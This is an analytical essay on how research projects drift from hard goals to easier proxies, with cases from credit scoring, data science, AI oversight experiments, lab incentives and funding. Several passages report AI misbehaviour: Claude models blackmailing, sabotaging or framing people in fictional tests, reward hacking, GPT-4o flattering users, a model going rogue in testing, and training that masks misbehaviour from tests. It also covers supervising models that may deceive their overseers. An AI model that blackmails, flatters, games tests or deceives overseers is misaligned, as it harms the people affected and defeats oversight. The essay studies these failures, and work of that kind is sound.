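CarCorp's project is an example of operationalization drift. Each replacement was reasonable compared with the one just before it, but small losses add up. Suppose each measure in a chain has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and the errors at each link are unrelated. After four links, the correlation between the last measure and the original concept is

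0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A team that compared each new measure only with the previous one would see 0.8 every time. (These numbers are invented, and nobody calculated them for CarCorp.)

The final version could have changed who got a loan. Some dealers might have financed a person with a score of 480, but CarCorp would no longer have sent them that person's details. Passi and Barocas don't think the matching version was clearly fairer, because it would have repeated whatever biases dealers already had. Because the project stopped, neither version affected any borrowers.

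A business analyst, Ron, later explained why the project had failed. He said people have good credit for much the same reason but bad credit for thousands of reasons, most of which the company couldn't capture in data. He thought a model could tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but nearly all of CarCorp's customers had low scores. This plausibly explains why credit scores were hard to predict, but not why CarCorp couldn't find good leads, which was the project manager's goal.

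Ron hadn't forgotten the earlier goal, though. In an interview the same day, he said the business team had "narrowed down the lead quality problem" to whether a dealer could finance someone. The fieldwork documents the switch very well, but it gives little reason to think that anyone mistook a score above 500 for quality. People had just come to talk about the last task instead. Passi and Barocas picked this project because the changes were easy to see, but they observed similar ones in several others.

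### Firm standards for prediction, loose ones for validity

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, how they had decided what their models should predict, and found five strategies. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. The term fits because the data scientists usually had to work with data collected for another purpose.

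| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a definition from earlier work | Predicting whether applicants' college grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions projects did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Defining "academic work ethic" as the gap between a student's grades and the grades their test scores predict |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney problems instead of heart problems |
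| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure in place of an expensive one, after checking it on cases that have both | Estimating reading ability from an early lesson in an online course |
| Refining | Adjusts a definition in small steps | Revising the definition of an animal disease with a vet 20 to 30 times |

Swapping can take a project furthest from its goal. One data scientist wanted to predict the health complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, which proved hard to predict from the available biomarkers. Kidney disease was easier, but partly because the biomarkers were closely related to how the data scientist had defined it, so the model may have been predicting something close to its own inputs. The data scientist knew this and accepted it because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, though a model for clinical use would have had to meet a higher standard.

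Several participants had firm minimums for predictive performance, but participants often relaxed their standards for validity to make a project simpler or cheaper. One used a cut-off of 0.7 for AU-ROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues think validity standards were more flexible because a single number can summarize predictive performance, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

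Projects drift toward whatever is predictable because problems with prediction keep prompting changes that problems with validity rarely reverse. A data scientist whose model scores 0.65 has to change something, and may well change the outcome being predicted. If the model then scores 0.75 but the new outcome fits the original concept slightly less well, the data scientist can decide to accept that. Hand suspected statisticians of preferring tractable questions, but this drift doesn't require anyone to prefer them. Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual lowering of a standard "standard erosion", and found signs of it in several projects.

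Most of the interviewees knew and said that their measures were imperfect, so they weren't sincerely substituting an easier problem. They may have been more candid than most, since the researchers recruited from their own professional networks and asked directly about doubts. The interviews also don't show whether the teachers and doctors who used the models knew about the compromises.

### The case for improvising

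Guerdan and colleagues oppose one remedy, requiring data scientists to commit to an outcome before they train a model, because people often learn what their data can support only by working with it. They would rather have teams set a minimum standard for every criterion, including validity, and then improvise within those limits.

The reading example in the table supports them. The data scientist wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers, but only a few schools had reading scores, and more testing would have taken time away from teaching. Results from the early lesson predicted the scores reasonably well where both existed, so the data scientist used those results for everyone else and found that the rewritten lessons did help. If the data scientist had insisted on test scores, the question would probably have gone unanswered.

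Improvisation can also expose a bad measure. Another participant, who was building a tool to score essays from one to six, adopted the field's most prominent measure of accuracy. A model tuned to that measure almost never gave a six, because it did better by predicting middle scores. Some students were rewriting their essays dozens of times to try to get a six. The participant noticed the problem by looking at what the model did and switched to a measure that gave students some chance of a six.

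One participant worked on a model to flag patients at a general clinic who might have celiac disease. It predicted test results well enough to pass any cut-off. But doctors had tested only people who already looked sick, whereas the clinic would use the model on everyone. The team considered several workarounds, found none feasible and gave up the project. The participant later learned of a biostatistics method that suited the problem, so the original goal may have been achievable.

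### Supervising an AI that knows more than its overseers

Alignment researchers have turned at least one vague goal, "scalable oversight", into measurable tasks. The term means reliably supervising AI systems that outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, including systems that may be trying to mislead their overseers. No such systems existed when researchers began to plan experiments on it.

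In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to practice aligning models that know more than the people supervising them. Researchers would choose a task, such as giving medical advice, on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Ordinary people would try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts would then grade the results. This became known as "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

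Sandwiching keeps the central difficulty, that the overseers know less than the model, but drops the condition that nobody knows more than the model. Cotra openly offered it as practice and conceded that it wasn't designed to catch a model that behaves well only until it can safely stop. Applying its results to the real problem requires extrapolation. Cotra saw no particular reason why the same techniques, if they work for people at several levels of ability, would fail once a model slightly surpasses the best experts, though deception by the model might be one.

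Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of Cotra's proposal. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others were about short stories of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested producing non-experts this way, by giving capable people too little time or too few facts.

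| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result for the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

The experiment kept the task of getting good answers from an assistant that often makes mistakes. But an answer key replaced the experts, and the participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to decide whether their method was reliable. On the stories, the participants lacked time rather than understanding. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing better alone than the model, since the design required people who needed help.

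Bowman and colleagues disclosed all of this and listed six reasons not to assume that the method would work on more capable systems. They also wrote that "incremental progress in this relaxed setting is nonetheless progress on the more general problem". That may be true, but they assumed it, and no result of the experiment could have contradicted it.

### Debates about a hidden text

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed another approach to oversight, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker AI judges the debate. To test it, researchers needed debaters who knew more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues showed a short story to the debaters but not to the judge. Because the stories were fiction, judges could almost never guess the answers from what they already knew.

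*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same device "to operationalise the oversight problem". Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges were also more accurate after a debate than after a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

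These debates keep the conflict between two advocates, one of whom is arguing for something false, but they replace a gap in ability with a gap in information. A judge who hasn't read a story could still understand it, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman mathematician might not follow the proof even after reading all of it. The debaters could also use quotations that a program had checked against the story, and there may be no equivalent check for an AI's unexplained expertise.

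Khan and colleagues state both limits in their discussion and call the setting "analogous" in their abstract. Yet one of their headline findings is that "weak judges can supervise strong debaters", where "weak" means only that the judge hasn't read the story. They plainly knew the difference, but a reader who remembers the finding and forgets the definition could sincerely believe that debate had passed a much harder test.

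Whether information is hidden seems to matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that in the experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024), debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when no information was hidden. Someone who relied on the hidden-text results alone would have expected debate to help more widely than it did.

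Researchers were still hiding texts in 2025, sometimes for a different purpose. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) justifies hiding them as a way to make debates depend more on reasoning skill. That is a reasonable use, but achieving it wouldn't necessarily be progress on oversight.

Some work in 2026 moved back toward the original goal. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who ask an AI to write software they couldn't write or check themselves, so the gap in expertise is real. Kenton and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that training a model with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks in ways its trainers didn't intend. Measuring reward hacking is closer to the purpose of oversight than measuring a judge's accuracy, since people supervise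 AI systems to make them behave better.

In experiments without the hidden text, Carro and colleagues had AI systems debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of people with no expertise in them. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single AI adviser produced no improvement. AI judges had mixed results, and some did worse after a debate.

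The improvement is encouraging, but human judges ended up not far above the 50% they would get by guessing between two answers. Comparing this with Khan's 88% doesn't isolate the effect of hiding a text, because Khan's judges had training and the debates were on different subjects. Carro's version also still depends on researchers who know the right answers, and there would be no such researchers when supervising an AI that knows more than anyone.

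### Training on cases like the test

An AI developer can optimize even more directly for a measure by training a model on it. Anthropic has tests that put its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how often Claude did these things.

Researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the bad action. Its rate of misbehavior on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

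By that measure, training on cases like the test almost solved the problem, but it didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations looked much less like the tests, but they produced the same improvement in test results with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better in the audits.

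This is stronger evidence of a switch than most field studies can provide, because the researchers could compare the score they had trained for with one they hadn't. They also warn that training on test-like cases makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those cases. Sonnet and Opus differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap. Still, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score made it look safer than it was.

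The audits are also proxies, as Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges about Petri, one of its auditing tools. Because the researchers hadn't trained on the audits, the results revealed that the improvement was narrow. If developers start choosing training data for its effect on the audits, they will need other tests to check whether the next improvement is equally narrow.

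## Accounts of product pressure on safety research inside AI companies

Anthropic, like its rivals, sells the models that its safety researchers study. Work on the next release can therefore compete with safety research for people's time, and it has an advantage because managers can see whether a product shipped.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave economics its standard model of a job in which only some of the work can be measured. One of its examples is a school that pays teachers according to students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, but nobody can measure how well a teacher encourages curiosity or creative thinking. A teacher who wants the money will spend more time on basic skills and less on the rest.

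### Ten hours and one reward

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has ten hours to divide between product work, p, and safety work, s. She values each at twice the square root of the hours she spends on it, so the first hour on either task is worth more to her than the fifth. If the company rewards neither, she makes

2√p + 2√s

as large as possible by spending five hours on each.

The company then starts to reward product work at 0.5 an hour. It doesn't reward safety work, because it can't tell a useful hour from a wasted one. She now maximizes

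2√p + 2√s + 0.5p

and moves hours to the product until one more hour would be worth the same to her on either task:

1/√p + 0.5 = 1/√s

Since p + s = 10, she spends about 8.6 hours on the product and 1.4 on safety. The reward has cut her safety work by more than 70%, although she values it as much as before.

The reward changes what the researcher does but not what she believes. If a colleague asked, she could say that she was neglecting safety research and explain why. The model therefore accounts for neglect, but something else, such as surrogation, would have to happen for her to sincerely mistake one kind of work for the other.

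Halving the reward would bring safety work back to only about 2.6 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when an important task can't be measured, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonuses. This works only if people do some unrewarded work anyway, which the two economists thought realistic. They also found that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

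When AI companies set up separate safety teams, researchers with no product duties have no product bonus to chase. But they still need data, models and computing power, and someone else usually decides who gets them.

### How the question itself can change

Suppose a safety team sets out to learn whether future AI systems could deceive the people overseeing them. Computing power for training experimental models is scarce, so the team studies the company's current chatbot. It needs examples of deception, and users complain every day that the chatbot claims to have done things it hasn't. When the team finds a remedy, engineers put it in the next release, but nobody has an immediate use for a finding about future systems.

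After two years, the team may be very good at stopping a chatbot from making false claims to customers. That is useful, but they may have learned little about systems that deceive people skillfully. Nobody had to order the change, and because people call both topics "deception", the researchers could sincerely think they had worked on the original question all along.

This team is invented, and the evidence from real companies covers only parts of its story, including access to data. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an industry practitioner says that privacy rules can prevent researchers from publishing work based on a product's data. This may discourage them from studying real products' problems.

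Companies also decide which results outsiders see. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a suggestion that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. It also finds that papers on safety and reliability from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had far more citations than those from leading universities, so the companies' choice of questions probably influences researchers elsewhere.

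Published research has certainly moved toward the problems of chatbots. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted AI safety papers by topic and found large changes between 2020 and 2025:

| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding of models | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling | 18% | 60% |
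| Agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act) | 17.6% | 0.6% |

The paper links the shift to the spread of large language models, and notes that work on attacking and safeguarding models grew as companies released chatbots. The early figures are uncertain because the 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of just 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations. A falling share also doesn't mean that anyone switched topics, since newcomers may have written most of the later papers. Someone worried about future AI also has good reasons, unrelated to sales, to study language models.

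### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Researchers have interviewed many people who work on "responsible AI", a broad term for efforts to make AI systems fair, transparent, safe and accountable. These people do different work from alignment researchers but face some of the same pressures.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Most interviewees said they had no measure that captured the effect of this work. Those in product teams often had to describe its effect in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, and some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than missing ones. Interviewees also said time pressure led people to choose short-term goals that were easier to measure. The study left out anyone whose job was purely research, so its findings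 may not apply to scientists in company laboratories.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the people with the most to tell may be missing. Interviewees said that colleagues were usually friendly but had launch deadlines to meet. Product teams often came to them only after training a model, when there was little time to change it.

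The clearest example of a question changing comes from "James", a doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team looked for connections between the company's platform and real-world harm. But to persuade anyone to act, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its products alone than by slowing them down, so its question about harm became a financial one. James saw no evidence that strong during his internship, and the company's data systems made it hard to look for any, so engagement remained the priority.

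James could tell the two questions apart, so he wasn't sincerely substituting one for the other. His managers might have been, but it's hard to tell because Ali and colleagues had only his account, and he had three managers in three months.

Some engineers in the same study may have come closer to sincere substitution. When an ethics worker recommended tools that compare how well a model works for different groups of people, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no right answer. An engineer who reached the number they were given might well have believed that the model was fair, but the study doesn't report what the engineers later believed.

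"Kate", another interviewee, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she was there to help make a better product, and found that everyone could support that. She chose this tactic deliberately, but it could have an unintended effect, because a new colleague who had heard only about product quality would have no reason to look for unfairness that didn't hurt sales.

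A later review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), describes much the same pressure. It covers 161 studies published up to August 2025, more than 120 of which mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said that short deadlines left time only for superficial bias checks, and some feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. This evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because most relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review also found improvements, including more formal company policies and wider use of testing tools.

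Most of these accounts come from people who knew that their work fell short. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners described priorities that reward speed and accuracy and treat bias as an accepted operational risk, which is different from believing that the problem is solved. Deng and colleagues mention one study that points to sincere error, in which data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behavior. But they seem to have lacked knowledge, and product pressure may have had little to do with their error.

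The pressure also depends on who is in charge. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that leaders' commitment was associated with 1.94 to 4.42 times the odds of each responsible-AI practice. The link may not be causal, because managers who had already adopted the practices may have been more inclined to call their leaders committed.

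### Why people said they left

People who resign from AI companies sometimes say publicly what their colleagues tell interviewers only anonymously. Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Fortune (2025) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

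Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power the company had promised it. If so, the team knew what it wanted to study but lacked the means, which is closer to the model's neglected task than to a sincere substitution.

A company's research can change without any researcher switching problems if the people who care most about a question leave and their replacements work on something else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that nearly half of the company's staff who once focused on long-term risks had left.

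Limits on publishing may have contributed to another departure. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, left in October 2024. *End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, interprets his explanation as a complaint that OpenAI policed his publications too harshly. This is a commentator's paraphrase, and it concerns limits on what Brundage could publish, not necessarily on what he could study.

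David Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models before he resigned in 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wanted AI companies to emphasize safety research more before they develop more capable systems. He criticized OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. A company that works this way will tend to study problems that have already appeared.

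*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson as saying his colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices, so he wasn't accusing them of bad faith. Robinson also pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Rushed work could have caused that serious failure without anyone changing a research question.

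An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin reports that OpenAI had shelved a launch that same week because the model failed the company's safety tests. This supports the spokesperson's claim about releases, but it shows little about how OpenAI decides what its safety researchers should study.

Former employees and the companies they left both have reasons to present events in their own favor. People who resign in protest want to justify leaving, and satisfied employees seldom write essays about their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so they had a lot to lose from a reputation for carelessness.

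These accounts are also a poor way to find sincere substitution, because people who resign over research priorities have, almost by definition, noticed that something is wrong. Researchers who had replaced a hard question with an easier one without noticing would probably still be at work and tell an interviewer that the research was going well. None of these former employees describes a particular team that made such a switch. An investigator could look for one by comparing a team's original research plan with its requests for computing power and its later results, but the companies hold most of those records.

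### What safety researchers gain from products

Products can also help safety research by bringing in money and exposing failures that researchers hadn't thought of. Several organizations in Rakova and colleagues' study created full-time responsible-AI teams only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be released. An upcoming launch gave the volunteers a specific model to examine and gave managers a reason to care about the result. The volunteers took on extra work to do this, and some risked their careers.

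Customers can have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers asked for it. They also describe companies that use incidents reported by users in formal audits. But users mostly become involved after developers have settled a product's main features, so they are more likely to expose a fault than to influence the original design.

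OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery in an update to GPT-4o, but users noticed it within days of the release. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it would add tests for flattery to its checks before future launches. A product failure had shown safety staff a problem that their own tests left out. But feedback from users had probably also helped cause the problem. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

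Users are less likely to help the imaginary safety team study deception, its original problem. They can complain about a chatbot that flatters them too much, but someone whom a model has deceived doesn't know there is anything to report.

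## Evidence on deadlines, short fellowships and research careers

A field can drift away from a hard problem even when nobody in it has a product to ship. Researchers need grants, jobs and fellowships, and funders and employers usually want results by a certain date. If a hard problem rarely yields results that fast, the people working on it will run out of money sooner than their colleagues, and most of the field will end up working on easier problems.

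### How a field can change when no researcher does

Suppose 50 researchers work on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. In each funding round, someone on the hard problem has a 5% chance of producing visible output, such as a paper, and someone on the easy problem has a 60% chance. Funders renew only the people with output. On average, this happens:

| | On the hard problem | On the easy problem | Hard problem's share |
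|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 2.5 | 30 | 7.7% |
| After two rounds | 0.125 | 18 | 0.7% |

Each round divides the ratio of hard to easy by 12 (0.60/0.05), so after n rounds the hard problem's share is

1/(1 + 12ⁿ)

Nobody in this example cheats or changes topic. The survivors never worked on the hard problem, so they haven't substituted an easier one for it. But a student who joins after two rounds will probably find only people working on the easy problem, and could sincerely mistake it for the whole subject.

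These numbers are invented, and real funders replace the people they drop. If funders fill every vacancy with newcomers split evenly between the two problems, the share of people working on the hard problem settles at about 30%. But among people who have survived at least one round, the share is only about 3%, so almost everyone working on the hard problem is a newcomer.

Longer rounds help a lot. If a round lasts three times as long, and each third offers the same independent chance of output as before, about 14% of the people on the hard problem and 94% of those on the easy one will produce something. The hard problem's share then falls to 13%. Three short rounds over the same period would cut that share to less than 0.1%.

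*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) makes a more detailed version of this argument about research methods. It simulates 100 labs that never cheat. In the simulation, rigor slows a lab down, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive. At each step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes, and the most successful of another ten founds a new lab with nearly the same methods.

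In the model, only one hypothesis in ten is true. A lab with the starting level of rigor begins a new study in 62.5% of time steps and gets false positives from 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. A lab with the lowest level begins a study at every step and gets false positives from two-thirds of the false hypotheses it tests. It therefore produces almost nine times as many publishable results, and nearly 90% of them are wrong. In the simulations, rigor eventually fell to its lowest level even when half of all studies were replications and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the original paper.

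The labs in this model pick their hypotheses at random, so there are no hard or easy topics. Smaldino and McElreath only suggest, in their discussion, that people who pursue complex questions may end up without jobs. Their real-world evidence is also about methods. They collected 44 reviews of research published from 1960 to 2011 and found that the average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. This did not improve over time, although statisticians had complained about low power for decades. Selection could explain that, but so could researchers knowingly running studies that were too small.

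O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted the model to risky and safe projects, with less gloomy results. Safe labs succeeded 80% of the time and earned one unit of credit per success. In one set of simulations, risky labs succeeded between 0 and 18% of the time, depending on the lab. When a risky success was worth ten units, risky labs took over the field as often as safe ones, although the average risky lab earned only about 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a safe lab. This happened because a few lucky risky labs earned so much credit that their students spread through the field. Risky labs did worse when students were less likely to inherit their adviser's success rate, as may often happen with a one-off breakthrough.

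The first example is harsher because its funders treat a breakthrough and a modest paper alike. The hard problem would keep its half share only if each success on it brought in 12 times as many new researchers as a success on the easy one. Some fields may reward breakthroughs that generously. But O'Connor notes that young researchers often have to publish quickly to get a job. The model leaves out this pressure, which might favor dependable projects.

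### Professors before and after tenure

American professors are a useful test because many spend several years on probation, then either get a permanent job (tenure) or have to leave. If this deadline pushes them toward easy problems, their work should change after it passes.

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 faculty members in 15 disciplines for five years before and after tenure. Publication rates rose steeply and typically peaked the year before tenure. This happened whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so career age doesn't explain it. After tenure, output stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science.

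Within five years of tenure, about two-thirds of professors had also taken up at least one new topic and about a third had dropped one, though nearly all kept at least one old topic. Their papers became more novel, meaning they cited more unusual combinations of earlier work.

After tenure, professors published fewer papers that ranked among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year, and each paper was less likely to rank there. The findings above fit the idea that professors put off risky questions until their jobs are safe. If they did, the easier problems they worked on before tenure led to more highly cited papers than the riskier ones they took up afterwards.

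The drop has several possible explanations. Risky research fails more often, although it should also produce some large successes. Professors may put less effort into research once their jobs are secure. Citations may also undervalue unfamiliar work, in which case the drop is weak evidence of lower quality. The new topics don't seem to be the cause, because among professors who took one up, papers on the new topic did better than later papers on the old ones.

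Novelty rose gradually, without a sharp break at tenure, so experience might account for some of the increase. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), Tripodi suggests that organizations that want innovation should offer people some security, but the team cautions that the patterns aren't causal.

The study's main weakness as evidence for the selection argument is that everyone in its main sample got tenure. It leaves out anyone who spent six years on a hard problem, published little and lost the job. It also measures novelty, which isn't the same as difficulty, since a paper can combine unusual sources to answer an easy question. And publication records don't show what researchers believed, so we can't tell from them whether a professor sincerely substituted an easier problem or deliberately saved the hard one until after tenure.

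### Longer and more forgiving funding

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) typically appointed scientists for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) often lasted only three years and paid for a specific project with agreed deliverables. HHMI's first review was lenient, and scientists' achievements in their first term didn't significantly affect whether they kept the appointment, though their achievements in the second term did.

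HHMI chooses outstanding people, so a simple comparison would make its funding look more effective than it is. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied on grants from elsewhere, especially the NIH. They dropped people with no close match, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and measured how much each group's output changed.

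They estimated that an HHMI appointment led a scientist to publish 39% more papers, 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations, and 97% more in the top 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. One would expect both more successes and more failures from people who had started to take bigger risks. The HHMI scientists' papers also used newer keywords and overlapped less with their earlier work.

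The two groups' output was similar for about three years and diverged only after four or five. A funder that reviewed the scientists after three years would have seen no benefit.

It's hard to know how much of this effect is due to time. HHMI also gave its scientists more money, freedom and feedback, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The judges may also have been good at picking people who were about to branch out anyway. Nintil's blog post *HHMI and NIH* calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that the approach would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues also say it's unclear how far the approach could be expanded.

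The HHMI scientists had more highly cited papers after their appointment, whereas the professors had fewer after tenure. This may be because the HHMI scientists still faced a demanding review. In Manso's theory, the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success, and tenure guarantees only the tolerance of failure. But the two groups differ in so many other ways that this explanation is only a guess.

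A short grant doesn't always determine what a scientist works on. In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money and put nearly all his effort into the third, knowing that his funding would end if he had no strong data in time. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007, and people tell this story because the gamble succeeded.

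Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of a grant's length. They asked professors across the United States how their research would change if they received a hypothetical grant of a randomly chosen size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not professors without tenure. The effects were small. Making a grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points, and the average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year.

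Myers and Tham conclude that grant design has more effect on who applies than on what recipients do. This suggests that selection may matter more than changes of mind. But their conclusion rests on answers to a hypothetical question, and a professor who has spent her career on three-year problems may find it hard to imagine what else she would do with the time.

### Ten weeks to produce something

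Newcomers to AI safety often work to much shorter deadlines. MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with experienced mentors, has taken on 631 people since late 2021. Its summer 2026 program lasted 12 weeks, and its autumn program lasted 10.

By the middle of the autumn program, MATS expected fellows to write a report on their project's threat model (how AI could cause harm), theory of change (how the research would help prevent that harm) and deliverables. By the end, fellows had to have a "tangible research output", which in the past has involved presenting their work at a symposium.

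The threat model is a good safeguard because it makes fellows write down something close to a target problem. If a fellow writes that she worries about AI systems deceiving their overseers, her mentor can ask whether her project has anything to do with that. But a report due in the fifth week or so may come after she has settled on the project, and she could easily write a threat model to fit it. The threat model would help more if fellows wrote it before choosing a project and reread it at the end.

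Most fellows also get much longer than ten weeks. MATS said that about 75% continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, and put the figure at over 80% for the autumn program. It also said that extensions make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. Extensions this common can't select very strongly against hard problems. Suppose half the fellows choose a hard problem and 80% of all fellows get an extension. Even if everyone with an easy problem got one, 60% of those with a hard problem would too, and fellows with hard problems would still make up 37.5% of those extended.

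Getting in is much more competitive, with about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 offers in summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of applications and later performance, recommends that reviewers keep considering publication records because they were the most consistent signal across cohorts. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that 75% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment when they finished. A fellow therefore has good reason to choose a project that will become a paper, whether or not the extension depends on one.

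### Conference deadlines

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which have fixed submission deadlines. The most direct evidence that these deadlines affect fellows is Henning Bartsch's *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, an internal review of a four-month extension with 36 fellows. The extension began on April 1, and the deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, was May 22. The deadline for an interpretability workshop at ICML, another of the largest, came a week later. Bartsch writes that such deadlines tend to be important milestones for fellows and "shape their approach and focus".

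This could mean only that people worked longer hours in May, but the suggestions for improving the program include matching the scope of projects, as well as their timetables, to conference deadlines. A fellow who follows that advice in early April will look for a question she can answer in about seven weeks. She may choose a good one and know exactly what she is leaving out. But if she later extends the paper and then uses it to apply for jobs, the conference deadline will have helped determine what she works on for years.

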